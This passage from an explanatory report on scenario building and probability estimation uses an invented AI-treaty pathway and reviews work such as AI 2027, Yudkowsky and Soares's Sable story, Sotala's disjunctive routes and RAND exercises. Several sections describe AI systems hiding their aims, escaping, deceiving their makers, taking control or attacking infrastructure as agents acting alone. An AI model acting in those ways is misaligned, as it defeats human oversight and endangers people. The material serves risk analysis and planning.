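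Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, doubt that anyone can do even that. They found estimates ranging from one in three billion a year, from Mueller, to more than one in two, from Allison. These are not quite comparable, since Mueller's book gives the lower figure for a single effort and quotes Allison's as covering a decade, but correcting for this would narrow the gap only slightly. Nobody has a record of nuclear terrorism comparable to the accident counts that motor insurers have for young drivers. Downes and Hobbs conclude that numerical estimates mislead, and that analysts should use models to find out where they disagree and then study those points. The comparison of 50 with 87 per cent is a small example of this. But governments have to set a budget for nuclear security even if no meaningful probability exists, and any budget implies some view of the risk.

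### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president, which Trump went on to win. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprints Silver's reasoning. Trump had to survive six stages, from the crowded early contest to the party convention, and Silver assumed a 50 per cent chance at each, which gives 1.6 per cent overall.

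Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used this case to criticise the whole style of argument. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, sets out the criticism. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets put his chance at 75 per cent. Silver's original figures gave him a 50 per cent chance at each of the two remaining stages, which implied only 25 per cent overall.

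The comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because the bettors knew how Trump had passed the four stages as well as that he had. A candidate who scrapes through has worse prospects than one who wins easily. Still, the step from 25 to 75 per cent is large, and Arbital gives several reasons why people who multiply stages tend to end up too low:

- They find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned by the time a late stage arrives. A world in which Trump has won the early contests is one in which the forecaster was wrong about Republican voters.
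- They include stages that the outcome does not need. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the convention, and it never took place because Trump already had enough delegates.
- They avoid figures such as 95 per cent, which sound overconfident, and settle on middling ones. With enough stages, middling figures can make anything look impossible.
- Sceptics have a motive to list more stages.

Yudkowsky went too far when he concluded that nobody should reason this way and called it "a doomed methodology". The multiplication rule is a theorem, and as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out, several conditions together are never more probable than any one of them. Someone who refuses to multiply has no protection against the opposite mistake of overestimating the chance that every step happens. Van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and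 the 10 lock problem*, discusses the claim that people commonly fail to multiply along a chain of independent events. If a locksmith has an independent 90 per cent chance of opening each of ten locks, he has only a 35 per cent chance of opening all ten, which is lower than many people would guess.

Silver's method could have produced a better estimate. He later wrote, in an article quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), that 2 or 5 per cent had been too low but that 10 or 15 would have been entirely appropriate. A 70 per cent chance at each of the six stages gives about 12 per cent overall. Trump's victory alone does not show that 2 per cent was wrong, since events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen. But Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him admitting that his team "basically got the Republican race wrong", and his reasons concerned how he had reached the figure, which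 he did without building a model.

A scenario builder can test his chain by merging steps. In the AI example, the figures for little preparation give a 12 per cent chance (0.4 × 0.3) that a halt and then a treaty follow once both governments accept that they share the danger. He can also estimate directly how likely a treaty is to be in force by 2045 if both governments accept this. If his answer is 30 per cent, he may have set one of the two figures too low, or he may be counting treaties that come about without a halt. In the second case, step 3 is not a requirement and he has found another route. He should settle which explanation is right before he publishes either number.

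### Arguments from many routes

People who argue that an outcome is likely often list many ways it could happen. Kaj Sotala did this for AI in a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. In a summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), he explains that most discussions followed one story, in which a research group builds an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics objected that this story depends on many specific details. Sotala agrees, but argues that catastrophe could also happen in other ways.

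He separates the questions that anyone telling such a story has to answer, such as how an AI becomes dangerous, how it gains freedom to act and how many AIs there are, and lists alternative answers to each. An AI might escape, but its owners might also release it to make money, or keep it officially confined while following all its advice. It might not need to be superintelligent if it were good enough at one harmful thing. In one of his examples, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions because it benefits them. In another, several fairly weak AIs rebel early, each fearing that a stronger rival will act first. An objection to the escape story, such as that engineers could keep an AI confined, doesn't apply to the gradual handover.

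Sotala does not put a probability on any of this. As he had noted in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), his routes are not mutually exclusive, since an AI that had gradually acquired power could later find a way to suddenly become far more powerful. That future would count under two of his routes, so their probabilities cannot simply be added.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* for people who hear warnings that AI could kill all or almost all humans and ask "But how?" They sort such events into five categories: unintentional killing, and intentional killing by a state, another institution, individuals or an AI. Every event fits at least one category, and they avoid the overlap by assigning it to the first one on the list that it fits. They tell a story for each category but give no probabilities.

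A complete set of categories helps check that an estimate has left nothing out, but it does not make the outcome more likely. Sorting the ways of dying in a shipwreck into five exhaustive categories, for example, does not make the voyage more dangerous. The number of routes counts as evidence only if each route has some probability of its own.

Routes can also share a doubtful step. In four of Critch and Tsimerman's five stories, companies or armies first acquire huge numbers of robots that can do human work or fight without human help. (The exception is a story about individuals who rehearse mass murder in simulated worlds.) If such robots turned out to be impractical for decades, all four stories would fail together. Let S be a step that every route includes. Then:

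P(E) = P(S) × P(at least one route is completed | S)

If every route to the end state passes through step S, the end state cannot be more likely than S. If S has a 10 per cent chance, the end state has at most a 10 per cent chance, however many routes there are.

A long list of routes can mislead even when they share no step. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as the mirror image of the error that Yudkowsky criticised. People who dislike extreme probabilities may give each of ten far-fetched routes a 5 per cent chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. If each route's true chance is 1 per cent, that figure falls to under 10 per cent. Few people can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance from a 5 per cent chance by intuition, and here the conclusion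 depends on the difference.

Different people can describe the same outcome as a long chain of steps or as a choice of many routes. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, Joseph Carlsmith modelled catastrophe from power-seeking AI in 2021 as requiring several conditions to hold together, whereas Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued that any one of several would be enough. Both are simplifications, according to the page, and a disaster might need either two conditions together or a third alone. Supporters of the AI treaty can similarly list three routes to it, while opponents can list everything that each route requires. To judge how likely the treaty is, someone still has to estimate the probability of the steps and check which ones the routes share.

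In the AI example, all three routes end with inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is obeying the treaty. Suppose there is an even chance that someone will develop a reliable way to do this by the time governments need it, and that the total of 4.8 per cent already allows for that doubt. The chance of the treaty would then double to 9.6 per cent if they succeed, and fall to roughly zero by every route if they fail. Someone building the scenario would therefore learn more by studying inspection methods than by inventing a fourth route that relies on them.

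## Presenting the scenario without making it seem more likely than it is

On the figures invented earlier, the path to the AI treaty has roughly a 1 to 8 per cent chance. That is enough to refute the claim that the treaty could never happen, but a reader who has followed the story from the frozen payments to the aluminium works may finish it thinking the treaty is quite likely. This can happen even if the builder exaggerated nothing, because showing that the treaty was possible meant giving each government a reason to take each step, and people tend to think an event more probable once they can see a reason for it.

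### Experiments on stories and belief

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in the same year, Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The second figure was more than three times the first, even though two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone.

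The results, published in 1983, included a similar test on 245 students at the University of British Columbia. Students asked about a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America put its chance at 2.2 per cent. Those asked about a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood put the chance at 3.1 per cent.

No forecaster in Istanbul contradicted himself, because each saw only one version. Mention of the invasion may have reminded the second group of a cause that the first had overlooked. In that case 0.14 per cent was too low, and the scenario usefully corrected the oversight. But the two averages cannot both be right, and a planner who relied on either group could not have told which was. All the figures were also below half a per cent, so the story tripled the estimate without convincing the forecasters that a break in relations was likely.

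The effect depends on the connection between the events. Tversky and Kahneman asked another 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. 58 per cent wrongly chose the second. Only 29 per cent of a different group made the mistake when the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men. Motives have a similar effect. Students who read about a shady businessman ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" as more likely, on average, than other students ranked the killing without a motive.

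A complete step in a pathway needs a motive, to answer the objector who can't see why a government would act. Adding the motive makes the step more convincing but less probable, because the step then covers only futures in which the government acts for that reason.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people asked how likely a cause and its effect are together first think about how likely the effect is once the cause has happened, and that this higher figure raises their answer. Readers of a long scenario may do this at every step. With little preparation, the AI treaty has about a 1.3 per cent chance from the present, but an 18 per cent chance once the temporary halt is in place. Somebody who has just read four pages about the halt probably has a figure closer to 18 per cent in mind.

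Just imagining an outcome can make people think it more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's record. In both experiments, asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it had no further effect.

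Later researchers found the effect with events in people's own lives, and that repeated imagining can strengthen it. The effect can also reverse, as Steven Sherman and his colleagues found in 1985 when they asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Imagining it raised the perceived risk when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, and lowered it when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. A vague or confusing scenario may therefore make readers surer that the outcome won't happen.

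### Tetlock's experts on the break-up of Canada

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who helped set out the criteria for judging counterfactuals, ran scenario exercises with political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Around the time of Quebec's referendum on independence, he asked experts whether Canada would break up. He then had them divide the possible futures into detailed branches, with different election and referendum results, economic conditions and degrees of bitterness, and give each branch a probability.

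According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts' answers to the simple question added up to 1, as they should. After the branching, their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were normally his better forecasters. The totals rose less among those he called hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, because they dismissed the odder futures.

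Some of the damage remained after the experts corrected their arithmetic. LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, that hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise. Collins says this brought the foxes' accuracy down to the hedgehogs' level. The economist Bryan Caplan concludes in his blog post *Mind Wide Open* that open-mindedness can go too far, because the experts raised their estimates for events that didn't happen.

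Canada did not break up, but the Quebec separatists won 49.4 per cent of the vote in 1995, so raising that estimate was hardly foolish. The sums are better evidence of a mistake, because they would have been wrong whatever happened. LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, but also mentions that exercises about how the past might have gone helped experts remember more honestly how uncertain they had been.

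### Does considering another scenario help?

Telling people to be fair seems to help less than making them work out an alternative. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave people with strong views on capital punishment some studies to assess. Asking them to be unbiased made little difference, but they were less biased when asked whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

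Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that after people explained one outcome, explaining any plausible alternative, not only the opposite outcome, weakened the effect of the first explanation. An implausible alternative did not help. Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual result had been inevitable, apparently because they took the difficulty of the task as a sign that there were few alternatives.

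Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) tested scenario training on real forecasts in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. They randomly gave volunteers 45 minutes of training in either scenarios or probability, or no training. The scenario training taught volunteers to consider more futures, but it also warned them not to give rival outcomes a total probability above 1. In the first year it improved accuracy overall, though less than the probability training did. Among people working alone, the average error in the first week of a question, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.44 without training and 0.41 with scenario training, but in the middle weeks it was 0.40 in both groups, compared with 0.36 for those trained in probability.

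None of these researchers tested a pathway like the AI treaty one printed beside a rival pathway. Most studied students and used short tasks. The results give a builder good reason to include one or two believable rivals, but they don't show how much that would lower a reader's estimate of how likely the main pathway is.

### Kahn's critics

In a passage on the uses of scenarios that the Hudson Institute has put online, Kahn and Wiener reply to the objection that only a paranoid person could invent the plots and provocations that fill military scenarios. They answer that such events happen in the real world and that planners have a duty to think about what can go wrong. They accept that a scenario may contain paranoid ideas, but say readers have to judge that by its plausibility. They add that some decision-makers are a little paranoid, so a realistic scenario may need to include some paranoia.

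This answers the insult but doesn't address which scenarios planners choose to write. If they write twenty detailed scenarios of attack and none in which a crisis fades away, their readers will find attacks easier to picture, even if the planners are sane.

The other objection is that scenarios can be so far from reality that they mislead people. Kahn and Wiener reply that they don't use scenarios to predict, that nobody can be certain what is unrealistic about an unknown future, and that critics should attack the particular scenario instead of the method. They add that even an unrealistic scenario can help a discussion by letting somebody show why it is unrealistic. This reply works if readers treat the scenario as a possibility, but not if they treat it as a forecast despite the author's intention, as the forecasters in Istanbul suggest they might.

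In *Thinking the Unthinkable*, published in New Left Review, an early reviewer of Kahn attacked his assumptions. He accepted that civil defence could limit the deaths in a nuclear war, and observed that there would be hardly any if everyone moved to the moon first. He thought Kahn had substantiated few of his conclusions about limited nuclear war. The comparison is fair because both conclusions follow from their premises, so each argument depends on whether people could get to the moon, or the shelters, in time.

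Philip Green, a political scientist, developed this criticism in *Deadly Logic* (1966). He argued that writers on nuclear deterrence presented political and moral assumptions in the style of scientific analysis. Precise steps and figures made the assumptions look established. A table in Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* is open to this charge. It matches numbers of American dead with years of economic recovery, from one year for 2 million dead to a hundred years for 160 million. The recovery times rest on a guess about whether the survivors would go on working, trading and obeying a government.

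Kahn and Wiener's advice to criticise the particular scenario is harder to follow when its assumptions look like findings. Green's objection does not rule out scenario arguments, because an assumption that merely fits what people know can help show that an outcome is possible. The objection is much stronger against someone who uses the same assumption to recommend a policy. The invented probabilities for the AI treaty could mislead in this way if somebody copied "1.3 per cent" into a briefing without the word "invented".

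### AI 2027

The introduction to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls the story a "best guess" and gives "predictive accuracy" as the goal, but adds that it depicts one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo, one of the writers, told Lawfare that it seemed to them the most likely future, but that the real one would probably differ in many ways. When Sun raised the objection that it was just science fiction, Kokotajlo answered that most fiction is meant to entertain or prove a point, whereas he had tried to guess what would happen. Calling a scenario the best guess about the future claims more than a scenario argument needs to.

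In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland, who helped write the scenario, said the writers had tried to choose the most likely course on the main points, such as the timing, the government's involvement and whether the AI would have goals of its own. They then had to fill in details that they knew were unlikely. He recalled giving a probability of only about 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals they chose for the AI, because any specific guess would be improbable.

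He also described a problem with always choosing the likeliest event. If a very strange event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month, a writer who goes month by month will always leave it out, even though the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent. A story in which every month is likely can therefore be unlikely as a whole, because too few strange things happen in it. Lifland thought they should probably have included more strange events, although critics could have pointed to each one as improbable.

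The year in the title caused a different misunderstanding. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that the story showed "something like our mode", the most likely date, and that their median, the date by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening, was later. Suppose somebody gives human-level AI a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, then 15, 14, 12 and 10 per cent in the next four years. The mode is 2027, but there is an 85 per cent chance that it does not arrive that year, and the median is 2030. In November 2025, seven months after publication, the writers added a note about this to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings".

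Readers interpreted the story in different ways from the start. A column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), called it a forecast in the headline and "a detailed fictional scenario" in the text. Manuel, in *AI 2027*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommended sharing it with newcomers and sceptics as the best-researched account of a plausible risk he knew. J. D. Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read it. Lifland told Filan that the writers had wanted this wide audience, and that a scenario feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which may have made the outcome feel more likely without giving readers any reason to think it was.

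The writers hoped that their second ending, in which the leading company slows down, would keep readers from thinking they were too confident in the first. Lifland said they tried for a while to write an ending in which governments gained much more than two or three months to make AI safe, but could not make the geopolitics realistic. In the published version, the company gets a few months and its new methods happen to work. The writers' failure to find a longer slowdown that seemed realistic is some evidence that one would be difficult to achieve, but they could easily have missed a way.

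A physicist who writes as titotal criticised the story's timeline model in June 2025. In one version of the model, each doubling in the length of the tasks an AI can complete takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months, after which AI could do tasks of any length. Titotal objected that there was little evidence for such a curve and that it largely determined the result. The writers accepted some of his corrections. This is a serious objection to the predicted year, but it doesn't support the claim that AI will never surpass people, since the same story could happen in 2040.

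The race ending depends on AI spreading quickly, with AI systems going from automating research to running nearly everything in about three years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that even very capable AI would spread through the economy over decades, because companies and governments need time to test it, adapt to it and trust it. If they are right, people would have far longer to notice and correct hostile goals in AI systems.

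It is harder to say whether the biological weapon at the end is a detail or a necessary step. Lifland regards it as a detail, because hostile AI systems that ran everything would have many other ways to kill people. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that the story gives the attacker vastly better technology but leaves everyone else's defences much as they are. If defences against disease, hacking and manipulation also improved, many of the alternatives to the weapon would fail too. His objection therefore applies to a step the story needs, which is that the AI systems have some way to kill people.

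In December 2025 the writers published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier models had. In February 2026 they graded the story's predictions for 2025 and found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the others were on schedule. At that pace, a year of the story takes about eighteen months. That spring they moved their dates earlier.

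Such grading is unusual and to the writers' credit, but it tests the part of the story that few people had called impossible. The writers had warned that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and that progress in 2027 might be five times faster or slower. An accurate prediction about coding assistants in 2025 is only weak evidence that AI systems will later deceive their makers and take control.

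### The story in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky used the Poland experiment in his 2007 essay *Burdensome Details* to warn against futurists who spin "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories". Long afterwards, he and Soares wrote the extinction story in their book. In that story, an invented company trains an AI called Sable with a new technique. Sable becomes far more capable during a single large run, hides its aims, escapes, and later releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. Survivors come to depend on Sable for treatment, and eventually everyone dies.

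Yudkowsky and Soares express much less confidence in these events than AI 2027 expresses in its own, but much more confidence in the ending. They compare the situation to a chess game against a far stronger opponent, where anyone can predict who will win but nobody can predict the opponent's moves. The comparison assumes that people would face such an opponent and could not take back a move, which critics of the book dispute.

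Some reviewers judged the story as fiction and found it hard to believe. Alexander, who broadly shares the authors' fears, thought the sudden leap in Sable's abilities made it sound like science fiction. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, made the more damaging objection that the book's case depends on a sudden leap that it barely defends. If AI improves gradually, she argued, researchers can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems. Max Harms, who works at MIRI with both authors, replied that the argument doesn't need a leap, because at some point an AI will be able to take over for the first time, and methods tested on weaker systems may fail then.

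If Harms is right, the leap is a detail of Sable's story, and Yudkowsky and Soares chose a distracting one. A slower story would have been harder to dismiss and would have shown readers whether the argument holds without the leap. The cancers are more clearly a detail, because proof that no virus could cause them in this way would spoil the plot without affecting the book's conclusion or Collier's objection to it.

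### Choices of form

A builder can put the pathway in a table before telling the story, so that readers count the conditions first. Some evidence also supports asking readers to estimate each part. In one version of the heart attack question, 65 per cent of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Asking students to estimate first how many men were over 55 reduced this to 31 per cent. Asking for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages reduced it to 25 per cent, and doing both reduced it to 11 per cent. But when Kahneman and one of his critics ran joint experiments in 2001, the error persisted in some versions that used counts, and they continued to disagree about why.

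Here is the AI example in that form, using the invented figures for little preparation. Imagine 1,000 futures that all start from the present.

| Step | Does every such treaty need it? | Futures that get this far | Why others leave the path here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI system does serious damage in both countries | No, a war scare or a trade bargain might do | 600 | No such disaster happens |
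| 2. Both governments conclude that they share the danger | No, but both need some reason to want limits | 180 | They blame each other, or settle for backup payment systems |
| 3. They agree a temporary reciprocal halt | No | 72 | One refuses, or trains in secret |
| 4. A treaty with inspections enters into force | Yes | 22 | The Senate rejects it, or talks run past 2045 |
| 5. The treaty survives its first alleged violation | Yes | 13 | The accused country keeps inspectors out |

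With more preparation, 76 futures reach the end instead of 13.

The second column helps an objector choose what to challenge. Showing that no government would agree to a halt rules out this route but not the others. Every route needs a reliable method of inspection, so the builder should note that condition beside step 4, even though it is not an event.

The probability also belongs next to the story, with its source. A phrase like "about 13 to 76 futures in 1,000, on figures invented for illustration" is less impressive than a percentage with a decimal point, and harder to quote out of context. A title such as "One route to an AI treaty" helps too, since people who never read the footnotes will repeat the title.

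Finally, the builder can write a rival scenario with as much detail as the first, starting from the same present and leaving the path at a named step. For the AI example it might leave at step 2:

"In 2029 payments stop for four days in both countries. Each government suspects the other, and both use the incident channel. In 2030 American and Chinese investigators trace the failure to a fault that arose in training, but in their reports each side blames the other country's parts of the model. Each country bans the other's models from its banks. In 2031 both governments pay their leading laboratories to find the fault first, and neither proposes a halt. By 2037 they have better tests and larger training centres, but they have not agreed a treaty."

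The rival scenario needs a probability too, because readers may assume that two stories of equal length are equally likely. The path breaks at step 2 in 420 of the 1,000 futures, but only a few of those would look much like the rival scenario. In others, the leaders retaliate, the investigators find nothing, or the banks repair their systems and everyone loses interest.

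## Using the path to test consequences and design counter-measures

A bank regulator who reads the AI treaty scenario is more likely to notice that payments could stop for four days in 2029 than to care whether the treaty could happen. The builder wrote the steps to answer an objector, but the regulator can use them to decide what to do before 2029.

We can begin with Kahn and Wiener's second question, which is what each actor could do to prevent, divert or help the process. For policy work, it helps to ask four things about each step: what else would follow from it, who could change it, what would reveal it early, and what a counter-measure would cause. The table gives possible answers for the AI example.

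| Step | What else follows | Who could change it | Signpost | Counter-measure, and what it might cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI system does serious damage in both countries | People hoard cash and firms miss wages | Banks and their regulators | More banks install the same model | Make banks keep a second system, which costs money and which staff may neglect |
| 2. Both governments conclude that they share the danger | Politicians in both countries call for retaliation | Investigators and the leaders' advisers | Officials exchange records after small failures | Practise these exchanges, which expose weaknesses in each side's banks |
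| 3. They agree a temporary reciprocal halt | Companies look for computing power abroad | Countries with spare data centres | American and Chinese companies sign large leases abroad | Ban such leases, which may annoy the host countries |
| 4. A treaty with inspections enters into force | Inspectors learn where the large data centres are | The two legislatures | Senators take public positions on inspection | Brief senators early, which also gives opponents time to organise |
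| 5. The treaty survives its first alleged violation | Other governments see how the two sides handle an accusation | Both governments | Either side starts delaying routine visits | Inspect at short notice, which may lead the armed forces to press for withdrawal |

A signpost is useful only if it leaves time to act. Each year the regulator can count how many banks run the same model, and when the number becomes worrying she may still have months to require a second system. If her first warning comes on the morning that payments stop, she can only manage the damage.

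If the regulator succeeds at step 1, both the disaster and this route to the treaty become less likely. That is no reason to leave the banks exposed, since people who want the treaty can work on a route that doesn't need a disaster, such as the trade bargain. The regulator may fail, so both governments still need a counter-measure at step 2, in line with Schelling's advice to constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents.

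### Counting what the counter-measure causes

Suppose the treaty is in force and an official wants to know whether short-notice inspections would help it last. She judges that each year there is a 4 per cent chance that it breaks down over a hidden violation, 2 per cent over a false accusation, and 1 per cent because one side simply withdraws. (These figures are invented.) If she counts each breakdown under only one cause, she can add the chances to get a total of 7 per cent a year.

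Inspectors who can arrive within a day would catch more cheats and clear more innocent sites. Suppose they halve the first two figures, so that the total falls from 7 per cent to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 per cent. But generals in both countries dislike foreigners arriving at a day's notice, and their complaints might raise the chance of withdrawal from 1 to 3 per cent. The total would then be 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 per cent, and most of the benefit would be lost. If the chance of withdrawal rose to 4 per cent, the total would be back at 7.

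Small differences in the yearly chance of breakdown add up. Over ten years, a 7 per cent yearly chance gives about a 52 per cent chance of breakdown (1 − 0.93¹⁰), a 6 per cent yearly chance gives about 46 per cent, and a 4 per cent yearly chance gives about 34 per cent. An official who looked only at the violations the inspectors were meant to stop would expect the ten-year chance to fall from about 52 to 34 per cent, but it would fall only to about 46.

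The total also gives every breakdown equal weight, though some are probably worse than others. A government that withdraws openly gives its rival time to respond, but one that cheats in secret may be far ahead when the treaty collapses. If a breakdown from a hidden violation does three times as much harm as either of the others, short-notice inspections reduce the expected harm from 4 × 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 units to 2 × 3 + 1 + 3 = 10. They would then still be well worth having, even if they provoke some withdrawals. The official might look for a way to keep them while calming the generals, for example by letting each side cover equipment that has nothing to do with AI.

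### Assumption-based planning

The table above starts from the steps of a pathway. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for the US Army that starts from a plan the organisation already has. Army planners were trying to look up to thirty years ahead by extending trends, but after the Soviet Union collapsed, even the near future became hard to extrapolate. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) argued that no single future is very likely in such times, so planners should begin with something they can know: the assumptions in their own plan.

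The method has five steps:

1. Find the important assumptions. An assumption is an assertion about the future on which the plan depends, and it is important if the planners would have to change the plan significantly should it prove false.
2. Find the vulnerable ones. An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event within the planning period would make it false.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
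4. Define shaping actions, which are meant to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if the planners would welcome that.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for the assumption failing anyway.

Only the first two steps have to come in order. Dewar calls the assumptions that survive this sorting "load-bearing" and "vulnerable" in the diagram of the steps in a later book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002). RAND's summary of the book traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

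Suppose the American government's plan for enforcing the AI treaty relies on satellites. The plan then assumes that any dangerous secret training run needs enough chips and electricity for a satellite to spot the site. This assumption is important because, if it were false, the government would need many more inspectors. It is also vulnerable because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

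A signpost might be someone training a system of a given ability with a tenth of the computation it took when the treaty was signed. Dewar and colleagues warn that planners must watch for signposts that someone has manipulated to mislead them. A government that had found a more efficient training method and meant to cheat would not publish it, so the inspectors would need their own researchers to find out how far new methods can go.

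As a shaping action, the two governments could restrict research into more efficient training. As a hedging action, they could agree now on lower limits that apply as soon as the signpost appears. Dewar and colleagues recommend finding hedges by describing a fictitious but plausible world in which the assumption has already failed, and planning again inside it. This resembles ordinary scenario building, except that the story starts from the failure of a particular assumption, so the planners know in advance which part of their plan it will test.

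Planners cannot write a world for every combination of assumptions, since ten assumptions that may each hold or fail can combine in 1,024 ways. They have to choose, and may leave out the combination that happens. Dewar and colleagues say that the method is no panacea and that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works. They propose to judge it by whether planners find it useful, and report that Army planners did. That is weak evidence, because people can like a method that does not improve their plans.

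### RAND's "Day After" exercises

Planners working at their desks can miss assumptions that become obvious when they have to make a decision in an hour. In the early 1990s, Roger Molander and others at RAND began running exercises called "The Day After". Players faced a crisis set some years in the future, then a later and usually worse stage of it. They then returned to the present and chose policies that would have helped.

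*"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) reports four series of these exercises, which RAND ran for the US Air Force with more than 200 officials, military officers, congressional staff, journalists and researchers. In one series, the central government lost control of the Soviet arsenal. The other three involved a Middle Eastern country using nuclear weapons to challenge American forces, a nuclear attack on South Korea, and a nuclear war between two newly armed rivals in South Asia.

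Most players wanted stronger efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons but doubted that these would succeed. They also found a serious weakness in American war plans. Most players thought a months-long build-up of troops and aircraft, like the one in Saudi Arabia before the 1991 Gulf War, would be badly deficient against an enemy with a few nuclear weapons it could hide. They preferred to rely on accurate conventional weapons and active defences. They mostly wanted to stay out of the Soviet and South Asian crises, though they were unhappy about it, and were more willing to fight in the Middle East and Korea.

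If the players had only discussed whether nuclear weapons would spread, they might never have noticed that the war plan needed safe ports and airfields. But the findings are the opinions of people in Washington, gathered for the Air Force, and Millot and colleagues went on to call air power "uniquely suited" to the missions involved. An Army planner would therefore want a different organization to run the exercise. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how RAND later used the same format for attacks on computer networks, with players from the telecommunications industry as well as government.

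In 2025 RAND revived the exercises for crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The 50 participants were 33 analysts and 17 current or former government officials. They played the president's senior national security advisers in a two-hour meeting set within the next 12 to 18 months.

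In the first turn, somebody has attacked vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are still spreading.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They would mobilise forces around Taiwan if China had attacked, but would need China's immediate help to lock down networks if the agents were acting alone. They could not do both, so they asked for a faster way to trace such attacks. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over. In all four runs, players wanted officials to set up a back channel with China on rogue AI before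 any crisis.

These results are directly relevant to step 2 of the AI example, where each government at first suspects the other. The players were told the answer in the second turn, so the game did not show that the two governments would believe each other. The leaders in the scenario have to work out the answer from records that the other side could forge. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI itself identified them, which suggests that a government might also have to depend on the firm responsible.

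Only some of the 2025 runs included the return to the present, which gave the original exercises their purpose. When it was included, players raised useful objections. They had wanted switches that could shut down compromised machines, but when they considered how to install them in advance, they worried about security, civil rights and the number of companies that would have to cooperate.

RAND has used the format for several other AI crises:

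- In Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company claims to have built it. According to Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work, while those who worried most about safety would give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China.
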